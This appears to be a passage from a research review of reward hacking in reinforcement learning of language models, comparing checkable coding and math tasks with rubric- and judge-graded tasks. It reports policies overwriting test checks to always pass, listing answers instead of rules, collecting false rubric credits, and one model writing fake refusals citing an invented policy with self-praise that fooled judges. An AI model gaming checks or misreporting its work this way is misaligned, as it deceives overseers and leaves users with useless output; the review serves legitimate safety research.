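One of his own examples also makes the two kinds of task harder to separate, because a flagrant hack and a misleading summary occurred in the same project. He ran several attempts in parallel at a task with a numerical score, and one of them cheated blatantly to raise its score. The model he asked to merge the attempts didn't clearly flag the cheating, although it acknowledged the cheating immediately when he asked.

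The essay also covers only failures that Greenblatt eventually noticed, often by running the code or asking a direct question. His experience shows that some work is hard to check, but evidence of this kind can't be used to estimate how many hacks are never found.

Another online post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, argues instead that the same faults look like reflexes left over from training, because they continue even when a user makes it clear that they are unwelcome. A model that was flexibly trying to please its user would stop. This reading is close to Greenblatt's own talk of habits, but it matters for transfer because a reflex should appear wherever a task resembles the training tasks, regardless of who is judging the work.

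The same author points out that OpenAI's Sol model is very good at software design, which no program can grade, and that it reportedly differs from earlier models mainly in having had more reinforcement learning. If so, gains from training on outcomes carry over to open-ended work, and the two kinds of task may not be so separate. A commenter replied that companies probably train for such skills directly, using AI graders with AI-written rubrics. In that case, Sol's design skills would come from that training and would not be evidence of transfer from checkable tasks. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

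### A difference of degree

The argument that verifiable and open-ended tasks differ in kind assumes that a program's check of an answer is close to the truth, but several recent studies suggest that it often isn't. If measures for verifiable tasks are also unreliable, both kinds of task may lie on one scale of reliability, and findings should carry over better between tasks that are close together on it.

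*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), comes closest to describing such a scale. It argues that a verifier should be cheap enough for training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, but that existing methods usually meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only a small part of what a user wants. LLM judges are cheap and cover more, but a policy can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers cover the most and are hard to exploit, but they cost too much to use at scale.

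The team then examine four sources of reward: unit tests, rubrics for web pages, users' reactions, and an AI agent that inspects whole codebases. Each captures more of the user's intent than the one before and depends more on judgement. All four involve software, however, so even the last is far from advice or conversation.

Faulty program checks are common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *SWE-Marathon* cites another audit that found exploitable verifiers in over 15% of tasks across five benchmarks. Careful design can help. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 *SWE-Marathon* tasks that its researchers audited, but none earned a reward.

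Zhang's own experiment tested how faulty checks affect training. It used short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version of the set with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a small model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and the extra tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then repeated the design with two more models, and registered the main analyses in advance.

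Under the original tests, about 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 such programs from the first model under written rules, and found that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4 to 60.5%. The first of the four versions of the rules gave a figure of 68.84%. Even for short Python problems, deciding how often bad code had earned a reward took human judgement.

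In about 12% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so training reinforced only incorrect programs.

Zhang could also predict which problems this would happen on. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. Zhang took the programs that passed the original tests and measured what share of them failed the extra ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training.

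The puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* show a different weakness. The model reads descriptions of trains, some of them travelling east, and has to write a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right label to each train in the puzzle. Some models just listed the eastbound trains. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, since a real rule would still work but a list of names would fail.

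On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took four of these shortcuts, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The researchers found no shortcuts in models that they believe had no RLVR training. Two open models trained with RLVR also took none, so RLVR doesn't always produce the behaviour.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original check and one with a stricter check that renames the trains. For the model trained with the original check, scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The model trained with the stricter check showed almost no gap. This was one pair of runs on one type of puzzle, but it is a clear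 case of a model learning a hack because the program check used in training failed to detect it.

Even in code, measuring reward hacking requires judgement. The Qwen team trained a model to repair software, with and without a monitor that penalised behaviour such as looking up the original fix. Across three benchmarks, the monitor reduced the share of tasks solved using flagged shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and these measurements, so the figures don't rule out that the model switched to shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise.

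The same team's work on web pages is closer to what happens in prose. When judges saw only source code and screenshots, policies learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code, much like padding in a chat reply. Judging from recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, kept the length stable and led to better results. A chat reply has nothing to click or fill in, so this remedy has no obvious equivalent there.

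Mixed prompts, such as a request for a sympathetic letter of under 200 words, fall between coding tasks and open-ended conversation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier attempts to prevent hacking on these prompts by adding a reward model or an LLM judge to assess whether the response also meets the request's intent.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of RLVR training does not help detect the errors a verifier accepts, and can leave it impossible to tell which responses were correct. Its proposed correction uses separate audits of some responses. A developer therefore needs a gold signal even when training on mathematics.

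Program checks are imperfect, but they are usually easier to repair than judges. Zhang could run a hundred more tests, and the puzzle researchers could rename the trains. But adding more judges of a business plan may not bring anyone closer to agreement. The scale may have a break at the point where more checking stops producing better answers.

Similar flaws may also do different amounts of harm. In Zhang's study, the model trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than the model trained on the stronger tests, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. False positives did not become more common over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two of the models. The untrained models already made most of the recurring errors that Zhang examined. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new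 ones, at least in small models on short problems. By contrast, exploitation grew during training in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Li and colleagues suggest why studies disagree about this. The errors in Zhang's tests are specific to individual problems, so a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is useless on the next. In *Countdown-Code*, a policy could edit the test file on every problem. The train puzzles fit the same pattern, since listing the eastbound trains works on all of them, and the hack did grow there.

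If the idea extends to judges, training on open-ended tasks would amplify flattery, because a judge that rewards it probably does so on nearly every prompt. Flattery would then behave more like editing a test file than like passing a weak test by accident. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues studied only identical wrong answers in a tiny network, but researchers could test it.

### Where the views predict different results

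The table shows what each view implies about the main points in dispute. These implications are inferences from the views' premises, and the researchers might not accept all of them.

| Point in dispute | One mechanism | Difference in kind | Difference of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hacking develops | Similar curves on both kinds of task, with different tricks | No clear onset on open-ended tasks, because flaws grow along with real quality | Similar curves on tasks with similarly reliable checks |
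| What happens when the gold signal can be fooled | A better signal eventually exposes the hack | Every available score can rise while true quality falls | Detection becomes gradually less reliable |
| Which warning signs carry over | Signs of strong optimization appear on both | Signs that depend on a distinct act of cheating disappear | The same signs appear but become fainter |
| Which remedies carry over | Limits on optimization help on both | Closing loopholes has no equivalent for advice or writing | Better checks help on both, but less on open-ended tasks |
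| Whether a habit spreads | A policy that exploits one grader may learn to exploit others | Cheating on tests is a poor guide to flattery | Habits spread most between tasks with similar checks |

Researchers could separate the effect of poor checking from the effect of difficulty by comparing how often a model oversells its work on checkable and open-ended tasks that it does about equally well. If Greenblatt is right that poor checking is the cause, overselling should be more common on the open-ended tasks. If it is equally common on both, difficulty would be the better explanation, and results from hard programming problems would be more useful for predicting behavior on other kinds of tasks.

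A second experiment could vary how widely a judge's bias applies. One judge might give extra credit for praise on every prompt, and another only on prompts about business plans, with the bonuses sized so that both make the same total error. If praise increases much faster under the first judge, as wrong answers did in the multiplication experiment, that would be evidence for a common mechanism. It would also mean that a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much hacking it will cause.

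The claim that hacks can be invisible is harder to test. If an experiment on open-ended tasks finds no hacking, someone who thinks these tasks differ in kind can reply that the hack fooled the gold signal too. A fair test needs tasks that look open-ended during training but have an answer the researchers already know or will learn later. Forecasting is one such task, since a judge can grade the reasoning now and events will show whether the forecast was right.

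## Does hacking develop in the same way?

If reward hacking is the same mechanism in verifiable and open-ended tasks, it should begin for similar reasons and grow in a similar way in both. A few training experiments provide evidence on this, and most build on a simple idea about what happens when people select for an imperfect score.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

Suppose the proxy reward for a response equals its true quality plus an error. Some responses score well because they are good, and others because the error happens to favour them, so choosing the highest scorer selects for both. Gao and colleagues worked out the split for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the share of each extra point of proxy reward that reflects real quality is

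Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of every gain in score is real.

In this model, true quality always rises with the score, only more slowly, so the model can't explain the falling gold signal that Gao and colleagues found. For quality to fall, the error must get worse among the highest-scoring outputs. For example, a lookup table that passes every test has a perfect score but quality close to zero.

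Their experiments optimized against the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy reward picks one, with no further training. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a formula for the gold score to each:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
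- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the damage builds up. Gao and colleagues chose these forms to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses by proxy reward. The gold score falls to 0.75 at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 responses, and to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. At d = 4, the response with the highest proxy reward is no better, on average, than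 the first response the model would have written.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score levels off and falls more gradually, because log d grows more slowly than d. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or damage. Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the gold score. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

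The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting policy helps until the KL divergence, K, reaches about log M, where M is the amount of data. Beyond that point, the reward model provides no more information, and further optimization risks exploiting its errors. A safe KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

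Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold signal and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain log M curve explained 99.0%, so the data show sharply diminishing returns but hardly establish the exact formula. They also optimized only by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and left policy training to future work.

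Both studies used reward models instead of answer keys, so the familiar pattern of quality rising and then falling comes from research on open-ended tasks. The question is whether hacking on checkable tasks follows the same curve.

### Shortcuts that the policy already knows

*Countdown-Code*, the number puzzle with an editable test file, shows how a very small amount of cheating can grow. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 worked solutions for fine-tuning smaller models. The model sometimes cheated without being asked when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. Of the 15,599 they kept, about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks.

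The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning them on examples of hacks, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on such examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, now hacked on 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, hardly ever hacked even after fine-tuning on the examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

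Another experiment always used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three small models tested, hacking increased most slowly when the share was 5%. All three versions of one model eventually hacked about 80% of the time, so the share affected only the timing for that model.

Each model that Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail settled on one trick. In almost all of its hacks, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model replaced the check in the test file with one that always passes. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without examples instead changed the target number to match a sum it could do. True performance stalled or fell as hacking became dominant.

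These results suggest that training mostly amplifies shortcuts that the policy already uses occasionally. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a prediction. Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it, so they multiplied the rates of production and acceptance to get the shortcut's exposure. They then multiplied exposure by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded uses per step.

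One of their runs had two shortcuts. The starting policy claimed expertise ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. In 0.6% of responses, the policy asserted that the answer was correct and could be proved by some theorem, which the judge accepted on 90% of problems. The policy exploited the claim of expertise first, from step 60. That claim had an exposure of 3.3 rewarded uses per step, against about 1.4 for the theorem. Someone who audited only the judge would have worried more about the theorem, because the judge accepted it more often.

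The experiment covered 14 such shortcuts. The untrained policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added each one to its fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They trained three versions of the policy so that each shortcut appeared at each rate in one version. Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the shortcut with the highest exposure was exploited first. The shortcut with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in six, and the one the policy produced most often was exploited first in two.

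Exposure also predicted when hacking took off. The winning shortcuts had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before takeoff, so a shortcut that earned rewards twice as fast took off in about half the time. On the researchers' fitted line, hacking takes off near step 138 at an exposure of two rewarded uses per step and near step 68 at an exposure of four. In the main runs, no shortcut with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps.

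The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges of the same size, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (97.9% against 93.3% balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of answer equally). But it accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, against 13% for the other judge. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

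Exposure predicts only the first shortcut. In several runs, a different shortcut later replaced it, and each time the judge accepted the new one more often. Once most responses in a group use the first shortcut, it no longer scores above the group's average, and only something more reliable can score higher.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the planted shortcuts made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than would get in by accident. To address this, the researchers did six more runs in which two shortcuts made up only 3 to 3.8% of the data. They recorded their predictions in advance, and exposure predicted the right shortcut every time. They also cite CATCH, the study of coding environments with built-in loopholes, as finding that a model's initial tendency to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

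### Why hard prompts matter

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. A problem counted as hard if the untrained policy solved it in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it in five to seven. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened.

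The reason is that GRPO reinforces a trick most when the other attempts in its group fail. In a group of eight, let q be the share that the judge accepts. An accepted response scores 1 − q above the average, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives its advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted response has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted in its group of eight (q = 1/8), and 0.54 if it is one of six (q = 3/4). An exploit therefore receives more than four times as much reinforcement when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of six. The difference was smaller in the actual runs, where the vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of early responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. Each accepted exploit thus received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on the hard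 set.

Problem difficulty also matters, because a shortcut becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. On an easy problem where honest answers pass 65% of the time, a string that passes 61% of the time is slightly worse than trying to solve the problem, and training will tend to remove it. On a hard problem where honest answers pass 20% of the time, the same string is much more likely to pass than an honest answer. This is probably why some shortcuts on the easy set never became common, although their exposure was as high as 9.4.

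The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Still, the formula isn't specific to mathematics and should apply wherever GRPO is used with a pass-or-fail reward, including when a judge approves or rejects a chat reply.

### Hacking a rubric one criterion at a time

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed record of hacking on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with a rubric. They trained on each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Measured against the panel of three leading models, GPT-4o mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b did so on 4.8% and 5.5%.

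Every 25 steps they tested the policy on the same 300 prompts and looked at the criteria it had just gained, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject, weighted by each criterion's importance:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

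Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of the policy's apparent improvement was not real. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed below 30% in both subjects and showed no upward trend.

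A judge that makes random errors will mark some criteria as newly met even if the policy hasn't changed, which may be why the rate was already high at the first measurement. The rate can also rise without any increase in hacking if honest improvement slows. Two other results make a real increase in hacking more likely. The researchers report that the number of false credits grew as well as the share. And on HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that level.

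This is the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described, in a modern setting and with actual reinforcement learning. Policy size again made little difference. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters both started near 39% in medicine and gained about 25 points. But each configuration had only one training run, so nobody knows how much these curves would vary by chance. A good score from the strong judge also didn't guarantee a good answer, since judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model.

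The hacks themselves looked nothing like a lone "{". GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge was satisfied with some of them. For instance, it might ask for rest and fluids, and the response mentions only rest.
- In 35%, the judge read something into the response that was not there, such as a warning that the response only hinted at.
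- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but too general, such as "blood tests" where the criterion named a particular test.

These proportions barely changed during training, even as the policy collected more false credits of every type. They were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one gave about seven times as many false credits.

### Planting a bias in the judge

The false credits in that study came from flaws the judges already had. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves, much as Khalifa and colleagues planted a loophole in their test file. (This group is separate from the Fudan team behind the proxy compression hypothesis.) Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to grade each response against its rubric and a second to check only for a chosen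 feature and add a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The policy trains on the total, and the rubric judge's score serves as the gold signal, so the researchers can measure how much of any gain comes from the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. They tested four biases on each: certain words or stock phrases, a tone of good wishes, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. Hacking developed in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the model rarely wrote that way on those prompts, so it seldom received the bonus.

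They define the onset as the first step at which the total has diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature is common among top-scoring responses. They apply 12 versions of this rule, with different thresholds, and take the most frequent result. The onsets range from step 68 to step 478.

To explain the spread, they checked whether good responses were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a bad one. A value of 1 means no association. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good response were about half those in a bad one.

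| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The use of features that correlated with good answers tended to rise sharply earlier. Wang and colleagues reason that training on the rubric reinforces such features even without the bonus, so the policy soon uses them often enough to find it. A feature that tends to appear in bad answers has to become more common even though training on the rubric discourages it.

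The reasoning is plausible, but six data points are very few. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Without the two self-praise settings, it is −0.4 on four points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps self-praise is slow for some other reason.

A check in the same study makes the trend look even weaker. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and write that the relationship held throughout, but their results don't support this. With the smaller bonus, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), so it should have started first. Instead, it started at step 316 and the word bias at step 133. The order was also wrong with the larger bonus. The larger bonus did make the onset earlier in both settings, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for the word bias.

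How fast a hack spreads after its onset seems to depend on how hard the feature is to write. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the words, the tone and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format hack spread much more slowly than the other five.

The damage also varied. Ordinary training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. With the tone bonus, it ended at 43.2, which was no worse than the original model but lost most of the gain from ordinary training. A stock friendly closing does little harm to a medical answer, and a reader might not consider it a fault.

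### Where the two kinds of task agree and differ

| Question | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gold signal stall or fall while the proxy reward rises? | Yes, in the *Countdown-Code* models that hacked | Yes, for Gao and colleagues, under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, and in six CHERRL settings |
| Does hacking always develop? | No. Two of eight models hacked without examples | No. Two of eight CHERRL settings stayed clean |
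| Does the policy's starting behaviour matter? | Yes. Researchers changed it and hacking changed | Suspected in CHERRL, but untested |
| Do hard prompts make hacking more likely? | Yes, for Lyu and colleagues | Untested |
| Does a larger policy hack more? | Susceptibility varied widely between models in *Countdown-Code* | Little difference for Gao or Mahmoud and colleagues |
| What does the finished hack look like? | One dominant string or file edit | Many small false credits, or one planted feature in CHERRL |

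The first row is the best evidence that findings transfer. The same pattern appears with reward models, rubrics and editable test files, in models of very different sizes. But the results agree only in their general shape. Khalifa, Mahmoud and their colleagues plot their curves against training steps, while the formulas from 2022 use KL divergence, so we don't know whether one formula fits both.

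The contrast in the last row may come from how the reward is structured and have little to do with whether a task is checkable. In *Countdown-Code* and in the mathematics experiment, a response earned either the whole reward or almost none of it. One trick could replace the entire answer, and once the policy had found one, it gained nothing by doing anything else. With a rubric, no single trick earns the full reward, so the policy collects false credit on whichever criteria it can. CHERRL supports this explanation. Its tasks are as open-ended as those of Mahmoud and colleagues, but a single feature earns a large bonus, and the hack has an identifiable onset and then usually spreads quickly, much as it does in mathematics.

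If so, the way a reward divides up its points may predict how hacking develops better than the task's subject matter does. A coding task that gives partial credit for each of 20 weak tests should produce gradual, scattered hacking. A chat judge that gives one overall verdict and strongly favors a certain phrase should produce hacking that suddenly becomes dominant. Researchers could easily test the first prediction by splitting the reward in an existing coding environment into many small checks.

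### Does exposure predict hacking in dialogue?

The largest gap is in the third row, because nobody has shown that exposure predicts which shortcut a policy will exploit first in open-ended conversation. CHERRL comes closest. Its second judge is meant to give the bonus every time the feature appears, so if exposure matters, the onset should depend mainly on how often the starting policy uses the feature. The researchers' explanation for the two settings without hacking fits this, but they compared onsets to odds ratios rather than to starting frequencies. Their training logs should contain the data needed for the missing comparison.

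Carrying the idea over to flattery raises some difficulties. A judge rarely accepts a reply just because it flatters. It adds a little to the score, so the false-positive rate would have to give way to the average number of points that flattery adds. Chat models also flatter often to begin with, whereas the policy in the mathematics experiment almost never wrote a lone "{". Since points that every reply in a group earns have no effect under GRPO, praise should grow fastest when about half the replies contain it. A simple version of exposure for dialogue would therefore be

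p × (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of replies that contain the trait and b is the number of points it adds. This formula is a guess based on how GRPO works, and no experiment has tested it. It implies that a trait found in 95% of replies is under less pressure to spread than one found in 20%, even if the judge likes both equally.

An experiment to settle the matter could combine the two designs. Researchers would take a set of everyday requests for advice and choose half a dozen traits, such as flattery, false confidence and padding. They would fine-tune the starting policy to show different amounts of each trait, rotating the amounts among the traits as Lyu and colleagues did. They would measure an unmodified judge's preference for each trait by adding it to otherwise identical replies and comparing the scores. Before training, they would record which trait each of three measures predicts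 will rise sharply first: exposure, the judge's preference alone, or the starting frequency alone. Half the requests should be ones where an honest reply scores badly, such as a request for feedback on a hopeless business plan, to test whether hard prompts matter here as well.

The experiment would take a few dozen runs, because hacking may not develop in many of them. Compute should not be the obstacle, since CHERRL used only about 2,000 hours of GPU time and the mathematics experiment far less. Getting a gold signal is harder, because someone has to judge whether replies that have become warmer have also become worse. That would require, at a minimum, blind human ratings at a few points in each run.

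If exposure were the better predictor, a developer could use a sample of a chat model's replies and an audit of the judge to estimate, before training, which bad habit the model is likely to pick up first. If the judge's preference alone predicted this just as well, the audit would be enough. If neither predicted it, the most precise result on how hacking begins would apply only to tasks with an answer key.

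## What happens when the gold signal can be fooled

The rise and fall in these experiments is visible only while the gold signal stays reliable. If a policy finds something that fools both the training judge and the gold judge, the two curves rise together and the hack looks like progress. This is unlikely on a mathematics problem with a hidden answer key, because the program only compares the policy's answer with the key, so adding praise has no effect. A gold judge or human raters, however, may share the training judge's weaknesses.

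### Refusals that earned top marks

Researchers at Meta and Yale found a clear case while testing whether judges that reason before scoring are better for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they adapted the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. Some learned to give only a score, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

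Policies trained with judges that gave only a score showed the familiar divergence. Most eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the divergence. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers then inspected about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become a successful person. The model wrote that a "platform policy" prevented it from writing any text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, followed by a note that the response had correctly refused the task. After the note, it wrote out an invented policy banning essays, word counts and questions about habits,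 and praised the refusal again.

The gold judge gave the habits reply a 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real and concluded that refusing was correct. After seeing similar tricks in a pilot study, the researchers had already added rules against them to the judge's prompt. They tried several more versions of the prompt, including some aimed at this exact pattern, and gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

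The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a reference model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of replies, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added made-up requirements to the user's request and met all of them in its own reply. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked down the other reply for missing them.

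Researchers who checked only the gold score would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. They could have cited Arena-Hard as independent confirmation, since it uses a different judge, different prompts and a different scoring method. They might then have announced, based entirely on correct scores, that a model with 8 billion parameters could write almost as well as o3.

Testing the judges before training policies against them would not have revealed the problem either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, which led to ordinary, visible hacking, scored 87.8. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which led to the refusals, scored 85.9. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that never saw the gold judge's reasoning. It scored 86.0, almost the same as the smaller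 reasoning judge, but policies trained against it showed the ordinary, visible hacking.

This is likely because a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so the same outputs fool both. But that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 also accepted the refusals. The effect was also limited, since the other two policies did not match the Llama policy's performance, and policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge still lost gold score as training went on.

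The result partly supports two of the three views on transfer. Every automatic score rose while the replies became useless, as those who think open-ended tasks differ in kind would expect. But reading a few replies was enough to expose the hack, which fits the view that a better signal eventually catches it.

### Two gold judges that disagree

In the refusal experiment, a human reader could easily tell which score was wrong. The second half of the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues is less clear-cut. They took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, which had shown little exploitation, and had their panel of three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The panel did this twice, once with each prompt's rubric and once without it.

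The three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without it.

The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, indicate what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
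| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged longer answers because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a named symptom or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much harder to list everything that could be wrong with an answer than to list facts it should include.

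It isn't obvious which verdict should count as gold. A rubric can help a judge notice an omission, such as a missing warning about a drug, but a judge without one can penalise faults that nobody thought to list. The prompt for the rubric-free comparison, however, was likely to count against a policy that had learned to write long lists. It instructed judges to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving the overall score.

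The number of incorrect claims rose during training, which is a more serious problem than length. But when the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, the share of its claims that were wrong hardly changed, because the number of true claims rose too. A doctor looking for a forgotten possibility might prefer the longer answer, while a worried patient might be better off with the shorter one.

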